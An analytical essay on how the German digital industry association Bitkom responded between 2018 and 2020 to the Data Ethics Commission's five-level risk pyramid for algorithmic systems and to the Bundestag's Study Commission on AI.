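# Bitkom's response to Germany's Data Ethics Commission and the Bundestag's AI inquiry (2018–2020)

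## The two commissions and the five-level risk pyramid, 2018–2019

Bitkom is the main association of Germany's digital industry. Its full name, Bundesverband Informationswirtschaft, Telekommunikation und Neue Medien, refers to information technology, telecommunications and new media. In 2020 it said it represented more than 2,700 companies, 80 percent of them based in Germany. It has no formal power over legislation, but ministries and parliamentary committees ask associations to comment on bills and reports, and Bitkom's specialists respond with position papers. In April 2020, for instance, it replied to each recommendation of the federal government's Data Ethics Commission in a 46-page paper that quoted most of them in full (Bitkom 2020).

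In 2018, Germany set up two official bodies to work out how it should deal with algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI). The federal government appointed the Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission) in July, and the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, set up the Study Commission on AI (Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz). Their subjects overlapped and their members exchanged views, but they worked under quite different rules because one was a government expert panel and the other a parliamentary inquiry.

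### An expert panel and a parliamentary inquiry

The Christian Democrats (CDU and CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) promised the Data Ethics Commission in their coalition agreement of early 2018. It was to propose a framework for policy on data, algorithms and AI within a year. In June the interior and justice ministries drew up questions for it on algorithm-based decisions, AI and data. The government formally created the commission on 18 July and asked it for ethical guidelines and specific recommendations. According to the Federal Ministry of the Interior and Community's *Data Ethics Commission* notice, the commission began work on 4 September 2018, with a deadline of autumn 2019.

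The Data Ethics Commission had 16 members, led by two co-spokespersons, the civil lawyer Christiane Wendehorst and the medical ethicist Christiane Woopen. One member, Marit Hansen, the data protection commissioner of the state of Schleswig-Holstein, described how it worked in *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020), an article in the German computer scientists' journal FIfF-Kommunikation. The two ministries led the selection. They chose most members as individuals, but three seats belonged to institutions, which could send stand-ins: the industry federation BDI, the consumer federation vzbv and the federal data protection commissioner. Few members had thorough training in ethics. Lawyers were the largest group, which Hansen thought suited the task, and far fewer members worked mainly with information technology.

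No one on the membership list appears as a representative of Bitkom, but Dieter Kempf, who held the BDI's seat as its president, had been president of Bitkom from 2011 to 2015. Hansen reports in FIfF-Kommunikation that all the members adopted the recommendations by consensus, so a former head of Bitkom agreed to proposals that Bitkom later criticised. His agreement does not imply Bitkom's, since he represented the BDI, whose members come from all of German industry, and consensus in a group of 16 usually means that people accept some things they would not have written. Still, his part in the decision makes it hard to describe the opinion as the work of people who had never heard industry's side.

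The members met every month for at least two days, and for a longer retreat in July 2019. Hansen recalls that they agreed quickly on abstract principles but began to disagree when they looked at particular cases, so they worked from shared scenarios. On 23 October 2019 they handed the government a 240-page opinion with 75 recommendations.

The Study Commission on AI had a wider brief than the Data Ethics Commission, judging by its full title, which adds society's responsibility and the economic, social and ecological potential of AI. It had 38 members, half of them members of parliament and half outside experts. It sat until 2020, so it could use the Data Ethics Commission's finished opinion during its last year. The Bundestag creates study commissions to prepare its decisions on large and complex subjects, and must create one if a quarter of its members demand it. The parliamentary groups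 name both the politicians and the experts, roughly in proportion to their seats, so the commission's membership reflects party differences. Members who disagree with the majority can attach a dissenting vote (Sondervotum) to the report. The Data Ethics Commission answered to two ministries and presented a common position. The recommendations of both bodies were non-binding.

### What the opinion covered

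The government had asked about AI, but the commission broadened the question to algorithmic systems in general. It regarded AI as only one variety of these and saw much the same ethical and legal problems in the others. A summary by the law firm Clifford Chance, *Gutachten der Datenethikkommission zum Umgang mit Daten und algorithmischen Systemen* (2019), quotes the definition of AI from the commission's full opinion. The opinion defines AI roughly as a collective term for technologies that derive a result from potentially very large and varied data, using complex machine processing that in a sense imitates human intelligence. The commission did not make its regulation depend on whether a product met that definition.

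The commission proposed to regulate the algorithmic system as a whole, meaning the software together with its data, the setting in which it runs and the people who build and use it. Hansen illustrates this with the spam filter. Most people do not understand how theirs works, but this is tolerable because there is a safeguard outside the code, a folder where the user can check filtered messages for mistakes. The commission also classified decisions by how much is left to a human. A decision is algorithm-based if a person decides with the help of calculated information, algorithm-driven if the output narrows the person's real room to decide, and algorithm-determined if the consequence follows automatically.

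In recommendations 1 to 35, which concern data, the Data Ethics Commission rejected "data ownership", an exclusive right modelled on the ownership of physical objects. It preferred more limited rights for people who had helped to generate the data, whether as the person described or as the owner of the machine that recorded it. They could demand that a company stop using the data, correct it or grant access to it, and in rare cases could claim a share of the profits. The strength of a claim depends on the size of the contribution, the interests on each side, the public interest and the balance of power between the parties.

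The commission wanted to encourage companies to share their data voluntarily first, and to consider statutory access rights only as a fallback, ideally one sector at a time. It was firmer on consumer protection, calling for measures against total surveillance, addictive design and "dark patterns" (interfaces that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make). It also wanted services to offer people a reasonable alternative, such as a paid version, to releasing their data for commercial use.

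### How the commission measured risk

Recommendations 36 to 75 deal with algorithmic systems. Their main idea is criticality, the commission's measure of how much harm a system could do to individuals or to society. Duties become stricter as criticality increases. The opinion's executive summary defines criticality by both the "likelihood that harm will occur and the severity of that harm".

The Data Ethics Commission judged severity by the rights at stake (life and bodily integrity, privacy, freedom from discrimination), how badly a mistaken decision could hurt an individual, how many people it could affect, and what harm it could do to society beyond the sum of individual losses. It judged likelihood by the algorithm's role in the decision, the decision's complexity and effects, and whether those effects can be reversed. Who operates the system can matter to both. A system run by the state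 or by a company with great market power may be more critical than the same system elsewhere, so identical credit-scoring software could rank higher at a dominant lender than at a small one.

The definition appears in the explanatory text before the recommendations. Recommendations 36 to 42, which set up the levels, and the labels on the diagram refer only to "potential for harm". Someone who read only these could easily conclude that the commission had overlooked likelihood. The closest reference to it is in the description of level 3, which mentions "regular" as well as "significant" potential for harm. The summary also gives no rule for weighing severe but rare harm against minor harm that occurs often. Under Recommendation 37, the legislator would write the assessment scheme, a list of criteria that would apply in the same way to every kind of system.

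### The five levels

The commission drew the levels as a pyramid, with the many harmless systems at the bottom and the few intolerable ones at the top.

Level 1 covers applications with no or negligible potential for harm. The commission wanted no special checks for them and no requirements beyond the general quality rules that also apply to products without algorithms. The full opinion gives the example of the algorithm in a drinks machine, which Bitkom cites in its response. The commission meant this level to be large. *Datenethikkommission revisited* (Wendehorst, 2024), a set of slides looking back on the commission's work, still lists the big "green area" among the main features of the design, along with a classification that others can check against a catalogue of criteria.

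Specific regulation begins at level 2, with applications that have some potential for harm. The law could provide for checks after a system is in use, require the operator to give information to the authorities, and grant access rights to the people affected. The commission's example is dynamic pricing in online retail, where prices move with supply and demand but are not tailored to the individual customer. It judged the potential for harm in such pricing to be mostly low, but still above the threshold because the pricing might hide discrimination. This could happen, for instance, if prices rose at hours or in places that matter more to one group than to another. Using such a mild example puts the threshold quite low.

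From level 2 upwards, the Data Ethics Commission wanted operators to disclose when and to what extent they use an algorithmic system, and to produce and publish a risk assessment. The assessment would have to cover risks to self-determination, privacy, bodily and personal integrity, property and equal treatment, including risks that arise without any personal data. It would also describe the data and the logic of the model and explain how the operator measures quality and fairness, for example through error rates for particular groups. Recommendation 40 only lists the published assessment among what the law "may" demand at level 2, while recommendation 49 calls such a duty appropriate and reasonable for every system from that level up.

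Level 3 covers regular or significant potential for harm. The level 2 duties still apply, and an authority might also have to approve a system before anyone uses it. Required approval would be a large step for a business, because it could no longer start using a system and deal with questions afterwards.

At level 4, where the potential for harm is serious, approval could come with much more detailed disclosure. Operators might have to publish the factors that influence the calculation and their relative weights, the pool of data and the decision-making model. The authorities might also get a live interface to monitor the system continuously. The commission said the duties "may" extend this far, without requiring all of them for every level 4 system, and left the choice to later legislation.

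For level 5, applications with an untenable potential for harm, the commission recommended a complete or partial ban.

The commission regarded algorithmic systems used by public authorities as particularly sensitive and wanted at least a comprehensive risk assessment for them. It would allow such systems only peripheral tasks in law-making and the courts. It suggested requiring the few media platforms that act as gatekeepers to public debate to offer users a balanced selection of posts and news, at least as an option. The commission rejected making autonomous systems legal persons liable for the damage they cause. It said a bank that uses software to check customers' creditworthiness should be liable to them at least to the same extent as if an employee had done the checking.

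### One law for all sectors

In Recommendation 43, the commission proposed putting the pyramid into law through a new EU regulation on algorithmic systems, abbreviated EUVAS in German and EU-ASR in the English translation. Like the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it would apply directly in every member state. It would contain general rules on which systems are allowed and how companies must design them, as well as on transparency, the rights of people affected, technical and organisational safeguards, and supervision.

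This is horizontal regulation, one set of rules for a technology wherever it is used. Under sectoral, or vertical, regulation, fields such as medicine, road traffic and banking each have their own rules and enforcement institutions. The case for the sectoral approach is that the same error has different consequences in different fields, and that regulators who know a field can judge it better than someone writing general rules. Some fields also have approval procedures already, which a second layer of rules could duplicate or contradict. The case for the horizontal approach rests mainly on the fields without such procedures, because people have no protection where no sectoral rule exists. vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2020), the consumer federation's review of how the recommendations had been followed up, warned that a non-horizontal approach would leave considerable gaps in consumer protection.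 Klaus Müller, vzbv's executive director, had sat on the commission.

The commission's own proposal combined horizontal and sectoral rules, so the phrase "horizontal regulation" describes only part of it. EUVAS would set common requirements, and sectoral laws at EU and national level would fill in the details, with both based on criticality. The authorities that already oversee each sector would have primary responsibility for supervision because they have the expertise, and a new national centre of competence would give them technical support. The Data Ethics Commission also recognised that EUVAS would need a clear boundary with the GDPR. It argued that algorithmic systems can injure people or discriminate against them without processing personal data, and that rules for these systems might have to be more flexible than data protection law.

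The commission warned that overly rigid and detailed laws could stop German companies from keeping pace with technical development abroad, and it recommended that the government also examine forms of self-regulation and co-regulation. Under such arrangements, an industry usually writes its own code of conduct, which the law may recognise and reward. The commission suggested an Algorithmic Accountability Code that would have given industry less control, because an independent commission with equal representation and a guaranteed part for civil society would draft it. The code would follow the "comply or explain" model, under which a company either follows a code or explains why it does not. The law would require operators to declare that they were willing to comply, and the code would then bind them.

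## Bitkom's answer to the Data Ethics Commission, October 2019 to April 2020

Bitkom responded to the Data Ethics Commission twice. On 23 October 2019, the day the commission handed over its opinion, Bitkom issued a press release saying that the proposals for regulating algorithms went too far (Bitkom, 2019). Its detailed statement followed on 2 April 2020.

In the press release, Bitkom's president, Achim Berg, welcomed the public debate on data ethics and agreed that society's values must apply in the digital world too. But he warned against a mania for regulation and said the aim could not be to turn Germany back into an analogue island state. He had few objections to the part on data, since the commission had also rejected a general duty to share it. He objected mainly to the part on algorithms. Bitkom argued that the commission should have picked out a narrow category of dangerous algorithms,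 but had instead placed almost all of them under general suspicion ("Generalverdacht"). Berg mentioned route planning, weather forecasts and music recommendations, and said that very few algorithms carry a risk of discrimination or a danger to life and limb. Bitkom considered it unnecessary to assess the risk of every algorithm, and impossible given their number. It held that existing contract, consumer, anti-discrimination, liability and data protection law should be enough to prevent abuse in most cases.

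Berg wanted more understanding of algorithms instead of more bans. On the same day, Bitkom published *Blick in die Blackbox* ("A look into the black box"), a guide of more than 100 pages on explainable AI. Its examples include the textile industry and a court case in which someone had to prove authorship. The guide discusses when an AI decision needs an explanation and how "local explanation models" can supply one. These explain a single decision rather than the whole system, for instance by showing which inputs weighed most. The guide is some evidence for Berg's claim that companies themselves want transparency, but it leaves each company free to decide whether a rejected customer gets an explanation.

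Ulrich Kelber, the federal data protection commissioner, who had sat on the commission, answered the charge of general suspicion within two weeks. In *Alle meine Daten*, a lecture of 4 November, Kelber (2019) said it was a mystery to him how critics could seriously see a "Generalverdacht" in rules that depend on potential for harm. He thought it obvious that the vast majority of algorithms belong on level 1 of the pyramid, where developers have no specific duties. So Kelber and Berg agreed that few algorithms are dangerous. Nor had the commission asked for a risk assessment of every algorithm, since that duty would start at level 2. But someone still has to decide that a system belongs on level 1, and in borderline cases that decision is itself a small risk assessment. Berg's complaint therefore still raises the questions of where to draw the line between the two levels and how much work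 the sorting takes.

### The objections to the pyramid

The 46-page statement is milder than the press release. Bitkom called the opinion an important contribution with many correct recommendations, especially on data, and described the pyramid as an interesting approach in principle. But it found it "very worrying" to regard algorithms as a generally risky technology. It conceded that the commission had made risk depend on where and how people use an algorithm, but thought the pyramid's five levels cancelled this out. It is hard to see how, since Recommendation 36, which Bitkom reprints, bases the assessment on the whole system in its setting. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen*, a later paper from a German network of AI experts, also treats criticality as a measure of how dangerous it is to use a system in a specific context. Bitkom's case therefore depends on its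 more specific objections.

One of Bitkom's objections was that the commission had never defined "algorithmic system", which left its recommendations vague and far too broad. This was overstated, because the commission did list the components of such a system and distinguished three ways in which it can shape a decision. The commission also chose a broad scope deliberately, to cover more than AI. But a list of components does not tell a manufacturer which products fall outside the law, and a legislator would have had to add that.

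Bitkom also found some of the levels hard to tell apart, especially 3 and 4, and it was right. The German labels, "deutlich" (significant) for level 3 and "erheblich" (serious) for level 4, are close to synonyms in ordinary use. Kelber offered personalised prices as a possible case for level 3, and credit checks by companies with massive market power for level 4. These examples illustrate the difference, but a lender with a fairly large market share could not work out its level from them. The level would matter to that lender, because only at level 4 might it have to publish its decision model or give the authorities a live interface. The commission had deliberately left the detailed criteria to the legislator, so nobody could have applied the levels as they stood.

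The objection about likelihood is weaker. Bitkom wrote that the commission spoke only of an abstract potential for harm and did not seem to consider how probable the harm was, although risk assessments normally combine the two. The commission included likelihood in its definition of criticality, but not in the wording of its recommendations. Bitkom cited pages 177 to 179 of the full opinion, so it had access to more than the recommendations. It misread the opinion, but a legislator who copied the recommendations word for word would have left likelihood out.

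Bitkom's best objection was that anyone who judges the harm an algorithm might do must also ask how people would decide without it and how often they would be wrong. A program trained on biased past decisions will reproduce the bias, but the discrimination existed before the program, which may reveal it. Suppose a bank's clerks wrongly refuse 10 in every 100 sound applicants and a program wrongly refuses 6. Someone who assessed only the program would count six wrongful refusals and miss that there were four fewer than before. The recommendations on the five levels should have included this comparison.

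The program would still need checks. One program can repeat the same mistake for every customer of a large bank, whereas clerks make different mistakes. Someone also has to measure the program's figure to know that it is 6. The commission wanted error rates in its published risk assessment for this sort of purpose, so Bitkom's point is a reason to add the human figure to the assessment, not to drop the assessment. Bitkom also complained more broadly that the commission neglected the opportunities of AI, but it overlooked Recommendations 68 and 69. The commission wrote there that the state is obliged to use the best available technology, including algorithms, and that the law should allow more automated administrative procedures.

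Bitkom considered a blanket classification in advance neither possible nor sensible, because developers write an algorithm for one purpose, extend it for another and then combine it with other programs in a new setting. The commission classified the whole system in its setting, so a new use could simply lead to a new level. The practical difficulty is who notices the change and when, especially with systems that keep learning after an authority has approved them. Bitkom feared that companies could then sell only "locked" algorithms, which no longer learn, or that the authority would have to keep checking indefinitely. The commission's live interface would have allowed continuous checks, but only at level 4, while approval could already apply at level 3.

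Bitkom insisted most firmly that risk assessment "must" be vertical (sector by sector), not horizontal. This conflicted with only half of the commission's plan, because EUVAS, the proposed EU regulation, also relied on sectoral laws and existing sectoral authorities. Bitkom called using those authorities sensible but warned that they might judge the same tool differently, especially on general transparency and design, and impose contradictory requirements on its manufacturer. That is a good argument for common rules on transparency and design, which EUVAS was meant to provide.

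### The case of the drinks machine

On page 25 of its statement, Bitkom correctly reports that the commission put a drinks machine's algorithm on level 1, which needs no special rules. On page 26, it writes that the thresholds are so imprecise that even a washing machine or vending machine would no longer be risk-free and so, in the commission's view, would need regulation.

The two claims cannot both be true. The mistake is to infer "needs regulation" from "not free of risk", because level 1 includes systems with little or no potential for harm. If a drinks machine takes a customer's two euros and delivers nothing, the customer has the same claims as against a purely mechanical machine. The operator does not have to label the machine, assess its risks or apply for approval. The commission stated this exemption in Recommendation 39, which Bitkom reprints on page 28 before objecting again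 that regulation should not start here at all.

Bitkom made a better argument on page 25, where it asked whether everything more dangerous than a drinks machine, the commission's model of a harmless system, would need checks. The commission's next example, dynamic pricing in online shops, was already on level 2. Bitkom considered it excessive to derive controls from the chance of hidden discrimination in prices that follow supply and demand. Much ordinary business software falls between the two examples, and it is unclear from them which level it belongs on. *Die KI-Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (Hansen 2021), a set of slides by another member of the commission, put supervised spam filters on level 1 with the drinks machine. A spam filter can make someone miss an important message, so this example supports the commission's claim of a large harmless area much better than the drinks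 machine does.

Bitkom (2020) also published an eight-page short version of the statement, with 20 main points. It repeats the claim about the washing machine and the vending machine, one of Bitkom's worst arguments, but omits the passage that corrects it by describing level 1 accurately. It also omits Bitkom's best argument, the comparison with human decisions.

### Three tiers instead of five

On page 26, Bitkom suggested an alternative that "one could think about". The legislator would permit generally uncritical uses directly by law and ban generally critical ones, preferably with a date for reviewing the ban. Everything else would be a grey area, where companies could proceed if they had adequate technical and organisational measures, the GDPR's term for safeguards such as access controls. Where a sector had backed these safeguards with a code of conduct, the law would treat the use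 as uncritical.

Under this scheme, an online shop with dynamic prices would probably fall into the grey area. It would need safeguards, and if online retail had a code and the shop followed it, the law would treat its pricing like a drinks machine. Credit checks by a dominant lender would fall into the same grey area, under the same conditions, unless the legislator banned them as critical. The commission would have allowed them too, but possibly only after approval and under close supervision. Bitkom's scheme is simpler for mild cases, but it has nothing between safeguards and a ban, where the hard cases fall. Bitkom's own objections also apply to its scheme. "Generally critical" is no easier to define than "serious potential for harm", and Bitkom does not explain who would check whether the safeguards are adequate.

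The scheme also appears to be horizontal. Bitkom describes one set of tiers, defined by the legislator, and does not mention separate tiers for medicine, traffic or banking. Only the codes of conduct are sectoral. Each sector's law could list its own permitted and banned uses, which would meet the demand for vertical assessment, but Bitkom did not propose this. As written, the alternative has the same basic structure as the commission's plan, with general classes at the top and sectoral detail below. The two differ mainly in who writes the detail and how much it can excuse.

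Bitkom and Kelber were closer on codes of conduct than their tone suggests. Bitkom insisted that a code must not be a paper tiger, especially if it brings legal advantages, because companies could otherwise claim the advantages without meeting the duties. It suggested that codes be officially recognised, as under the GDPR. Kelber accepted sectoral codes as a possible form of regulation for level 2, provided that the supervisory authorities approved them and that they included certified development processes and tests of the training data. Bitkom instead saw a code as a way back to the unregulated tier. The Datenethikkommission had written in the German summary of its opinion that codes were not enough where fundamental rights are at stake, because a democratically legitimate legislator has to decide such matters.

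### New duties and a new EU law

On EUVAS, Bitkom asked whether algorithms were new enough to need horizontal rules at this early stage, and where exactly existing law fell short. A new EU regulation with sectoral additions would create an entirely new legal framework, which could duplicate or contradict the GDPR. Bitkom would have preferred practical guidance, such as administrative rules for public bodies and handbooks for companies. It also wanted evidence that systems which process no personal data can do enough harm to justify regulation, and found the opinion's evidence insufficient. The request was fair, but the commission's pricing example points to such a case, since a shop can vary its prices by hour or place without processing data about individual customers.

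Bitkom was less consistent on whether existing law was enough. In the press release, it had said that existing law was enough in "most cases". In the statement, it wrote without qualification that the existing framework suffices to prevent discrimination and other possible harm. If that is right, it is unclear why Bitkom's own three-tier scheme needed a new ban on critical uses. Bitkom also worried that Germany might be unable to use algorithms developed for the world market even though EU law allowed them. A purely national law could have that effect, but the commission had proposed an EU regulation, EUVAS. Kelber expected the regulation to help developers by giving them legal certainty and equal conditions, if the EU applied it to everyone who sells in the European market.

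The commission wanted operators to label systems from level 2 upwards. Bitkom considered a general labelling duty impractical and feared that a label would make algorithms look dangerous. It argued that people who get everything they asked for gain nothing from knowing that a machine decided. Those who receive an unfavourable decision could instead have a right to a manual review, which would be more useful to them than a label. They can use that right only if they know that software was involved, so the proposal still requires some form of notice. Bitkom did not separately address the commission's other case for labels, in which someone might mistake a machine for a human, and noted only that the German states' new media treaty already covered social bots. The consumer federation vzbv considered labels particularly necessary in such cases. Its *Handlungsempfehlungen der Datenethikkommission*,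 an October 2019 list of tasks for the government, gives voice-based systems as an example.

Risk assessments are expensive if companies take them seriously, especially for small companies and start-ups relative to their size. Drawing on experience with the GDPR's data protection impact assessments, Bitkom said that assessments become redundant once a procedure is well established. It wanted to limit them to new procedures for new purposes. The limit is sensible, but it exempts less than Bitkom may have hoped. In objecting to the five levels, Bitkom had argued that algorithms keep moving into new settings. If so, they keep acquiring new purposes and therefore keep needing assessments. Bitkom also asked who would define and check the measures of quality and fairness, which the recommendation does not specify.

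On approval, Bitkom similarly asked whether companies would classify their own systems or an authority would do so beforehand. It also asked who would receive the extensive disclosures required at level 4, and how the law would protect trade secrets. Under the recommendation, companies might have to publish the details for everyone but provide the live interface only to the authorities, which answers the first of these two questions. The recommendation does not mention trade secrets, although in Recommendation 48 the commission wanted safeguards for operators' interests when journalists or researchers ask for information. Bitkom's concern about trade secrets was legitimate, because publication is irreversible and competitors can read whatever the public can.

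Bitkom's firmest position on damages was its rejection of strict liability (Gefährdungshaftung), under which someone pays for damage without having been at fault. Bitkom argued that German law reserves strict liability for exceptionally dangerous activities, and that most applications are not exceptionally dangerous. It said a general rule for algorithmic systems would create a huge business risk and set back their development in Europe. But the commission had not proposed a general rule. In Recommendation 75 it considered selective changes to fault-based liability, new cases of strict liability, or both, depending on the product and its criticality. Bitkom's doubts about the commission's bank example are better founded. The commission wanted a bank to be liable for its credit-checking software as it is for an employee, but that rule requires the employee to have been at fault. Software cannot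 be negligent, so the law would need another standard for its mistakes.

### Where they agreed

Bitkom agreed with the commission on much, especially on data. Like the commission, it opposed an ownership right in data and preferred encouraging companies to share data voluntarily. The commission was cautiously open to statutory access rights in selected sectors, while Bitkom wanted them confined to specific areas after careful analysis. Bitkom also welcomed the plans for open government data, for data trustees who manage people's data on their behalf, and for standards on anonymisation. Its main objection on data was to the duty to offer an alternative to paying with data. It argued that requiring a paid version would interfere disproportionately with business models that rely on advertising, and warned that only some citizens could afford the more private service.

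On algorithmic systems, Bitkom and the commission agreed mostly about institutions. Bitkom welcomed more staff and money for regulators, though it wanted the data protection authorities to use some of the new posts to advise companies. It supported a national competence centre to help authorities understand algorithms, and added that better understanding might sometimes lead them not to regulate. It wanted more self-regulation and co-regulation, but thought the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Code should be voluntary. Like the commission, it opposed legal personhood for machines. It argued that people and companies have an interest in controlling an AI system as long as they remain liable for what it does. It also agreed that software should not replace judges or legislators, but thought building permits could be fully automated. Applicants who received a partly unfavourable decision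 would first be able to file a simple objection that obliged a human to decide.

The consumer federation vzbv and the data protection commissioner, Kelber, shared several of these positions. vzbv also opposed data ownership and wanted the competence centre and stronger authorities. But its first demand was that the government push for EUVAS, and it wanted risk assessments to be compulsory and published. It also wanted to extend the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to decisions that software prepares and people then adopt, often without checking. vzbv's *Recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission* (2019), addressed to EU legislators, called the proposals suitable for reducing the risks of AI while using its opportunities. Kelber was just as positive, and a press release from his office, BfDI's *Bericht der Datenethikkommission stärkt Datenschutz* (2019), singled out effective control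 of algorithms as one of the demands that deserve attention. This praise was not independent, since Kelber and vzbv's executive director had both helped write the opinion.

The dispute rested on two opposite beliefs about trust. Bitkom thought people would not come to trust digital products if the state treated even a drinks machine as potentially harmful. Kelber called trust the currency of digitalisation, said some business associations carelessly forgot this, and thought Germany's stricter laws could make German providers of data management services more credible. Neither produced much evidence. Bitkom cited its own survey, in which 95 percent of companies said they could not fully implement the GDPR, and wrote that the difficulty had already reduced trust among companies and consumers. The figure shows that companies found the GDPR hard to comply with, but it doesn't measure whether regulating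 a product makes consumers trust it more or less.

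## Bitkom and the Bundestag's Study Commission on AI, 2018–2020

Bitkom commented on the Data Ethics Commission from outside, but Susanne Dehmel, who was responsible for law and security in Bitkom's management, was one of the 19 outside experts on the Bundestag's Study Commission on AI. She took part in the handover of the final report, and the caption to the Bundestag's photograph of the occasion, *Übergabe von Berichten* (2020), gives her affiliation as Bitkom.

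The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a membership list from June of that year, places Dehmel under the CDU/CSU. Each parliamentary group chose its own experts, so it was the CDU/CSU that chose her. The commission did much of its work in six project groups, and each of the Bundestag's six parliamentary groups chaired one of them. Dehmel belonged to two, one on health and one on work, education and research. In the second she sat with Lothar Schröder, an expert for the SPD, who had been on the national executive of the services union ver.di until September 2019. Schröder also belonged to the project group on the economy, but Dehmel did not.

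Dehmel's seat on the commission gave Bitkom a steadier presence than eco, the internet industry association, could get from a single session. According to eco's *Enquête Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), its board member Norbert Pohlmann took part as an expert in the meeting of 3 June 2019. But Dehmel was only one of 38 members, and her membership does not show which passages she shaped or opposed.

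*Politische Positionierung im KI-Bereich*, a set of slides by Bitkom's head of AI, Nabil Alsabah, lists the Study Commission among the subjects of Bitkom's political papers. Bitkom's public position is clearest in two short statements by its president, Achim Berg, on the commission's interim and final reports. Both name Dehmel as a contact at Bitkom but don't mention that she sat on the commission, so a reader could easily have taken Berg's praise for an outsider's view.

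### The interim report, December 2019

The Bundestag debated the interim report on 20 December 2019. In its statement that day, Bitkom (2019) called for work on the proposals to begin the next day, without waiting until every clever and important thought was on paper. Berg wanted to start with health care. He supported the experts' proposals to build a national register of medical care and to give researchers better access to data, partly through uniform data protection rules for the health sector. He also wanted new technologies to be approved faster and their costs to be reimbursed, at least temporarily, during a test phase.

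These proposals give some idea of what Bitkom meant by sectoral regulation. They would change the rules of one field through its own institutions, and most would make it easier to use AI there. Berg did not mention any new safeguards for patients, which is understandable in a short press statement. But wider access to health data and faster approval both make existing safeguards more important.

Berg also thought Germany could not promote AI in every field and should concentrate on a few outstanding ones, because almost all software would soon count as AI. Germany led the world in computed tomography scanners, he argued, and should now lead in AI-supported diagnosis and treatment. It supplied the world with gearboxes and drivetrains, and should also supply the AI control systems for autonomous cars and aircraft. He was speaking about funding, but his point also applies to legislation, because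 a law on "AI" would then cover almost all software. This is a better argument against a separate AI law than any Bitkom gave in its statement on the final report. It is also a reason for such a law to sort uses by risk, as the Data Ethics Commission had proposed.

Two days before the debate, the project group on the economy had summarised its results in the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019). The summary lists ideas the group had discussed, including "sandboxes" for trying things out quickly and shared data spaces for companies. In a footnote, a minority objected that only AI that serves the common good deserved public support, not AI as such. Berg chose his priorities mainly by where German industry could lead. Medical AI would meet both criteria, but an AI control system for aircraft might meet only Berg's.

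Some members of parliament wanted speed for a different reason. In a written question, which the Bundestag (2020) published in April with the government's reply, they asked for the commission's recommendations to enter government policy promptly. They feared that developments in the meantime would establish conditions contrary to the common good.

### What the final report recommended on risk

The commission delivered its final report of about 800 pages on 28 October 2020, after 94 meetings of the full commission and its project groups. According to the Bundestag's English summary, the project groups wrote about their own fields, and the members then jointly chose topics common to all the groups for a general section. Members attached 71 dissenting votes and 6 replies to those votes.

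A month later, Schröder and Röspel (2020) published a selection of passages from the report for trade-union readers. René Röspel led the SPD's members on the commission and chaired the project group on work. He and Schröder reprinted the passages unchanged, with page numbers, but listed Schröder's personal preferences among their selection criteria. The selection is therefore good evidence of the report's wording, but not of its overall balance.

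The commission concentrated on systems that learn from data and used "AI system" to mean these, a much narrower term than the Data Ethics Commission's "algorithmic system". It made three recommendations on risk (p. 64). One was that Germany should press for the European Commission's White Paper on AI to become a common EU strategy for both general and sector-specific risks. The strategy could include, for example, certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments. Another was to promote practical risk management in companies and public authorities through standards and examples of good practice.

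The third recommendation was the closest to Bitkom's position. The commission wanted to avoid a "Pauschalverdacht" (blanket suspicion) of AI systems and to limit requirements to high-risk applications. Bitkom had made almost the same complaint against the Data Ethics Commission a year earlier, using the word "Generalverdacht". Dehmel may have brought the idea into the commission, but Berg had already made it public, so any member could have taken it up.

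The same recommendation applies the Data Ethics Commission's central idea by making any transparency requirements depend on the system's criticality ("Kritikalität") in the particular case. The Study Commission thus used the measure behind the risk pyramid, but without the five levels and with no new duties for milder cases. An online shop with dynamic prices, the Data Ethics Commission's example for level 2, would probably have had none. However, the recommendation does not define high risk, so this boundary was no clearer than those between the pyramid's levels, which Bitkom had criticised as vague.

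The commission also agreed with Bitkom that much existing law already applied to AI. It listed data protection, competition, copyright, anti-discrimination, employment and product liability law, along with special rules for fields such as medical devices and road traffic. But it found a gap in public administration, where no statute specifically covered software that only advises the caseworker making a decision. If a program recommends refusing a benefit and caseworkers almost always follow such recommendations, its recommendation has much of the effect of a decision, although a human signs the letter. The commission concluded that the need for a law depended largely on how far such recommendations restrict caseworkers' independence, which researchers would have to find out.

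Administrative law already limits fully automated decisions. The commission wrote that an authority may use them only where a statute explicitly allows it and prescribes a fixed result once certain conditions are met. If officials have discretion, a court must be able to review their reasons, so a system whose reasoning nobody can inspect is unsuitable. Bitkom's idea of fully automated building permits would therefore depend on building law as well as the quality of the software.

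### Berg's objection to a separate AI law

In its statement on the day of the handover, Bitkom (2020) praised the report as a mammoth work and a work of reference that would remain useful. Berg wanted research and funding to focus more on putting AI to use, especially in small and medium-sized companies and public administration, and he asked for a campaign to educate the public about AI. The report supported his first demand. Its project group on the economy cited a study for the economics ministry in which only 5 percent of companies said they used AI and 75 percent said it was not relevant to them.

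Berg went further than the commission on data. He wanted data availability and data sovereignty to replace "Datensparsamkeit", the principle of collecting as little personal data as possible. Data minimisation is a basic principle of the GDPR, so his demand, taken literally, would mean changing the regulation. The commission wanted to keep the GDPR's balance between data protection and innovation. It proposed to clear up uncertainties about AI partly through codes of conduct and certification, which Bitkom also favoured. It suggested examining whether deliberately re-identifying people in anonymised data should be a crime.

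The commission also saw uncertainty about competition law as an obstacle to data sharing, a point Berg did not mention. Companies with little data could pool it to compete with the large platforms, but such plans often fail because they might break the law. Clearer competition rules could make more data available without weakening data protection, at least where the data are not about people.

Berg supported his case with a Bitkom survey finding that two thirds of Germans saw AI mainly as an opportunity. Half a year earlier, Bitkom had complained in its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020) that fear mostly drove the German debate on AI. Both can be true, since the loudest voices in a debate may not represent the public. But if most people were already optimistic, it is harder to argue that talk of risk was putting them off. Andreas Steier, a CDU member who sat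 in both of Dehmel's project groups, took the survey as a sign that the commission had helped to increase acceptance. A survey of general attitudes cannot show that, and the project group on the economy described acceptance in Germany as still ambivalent.

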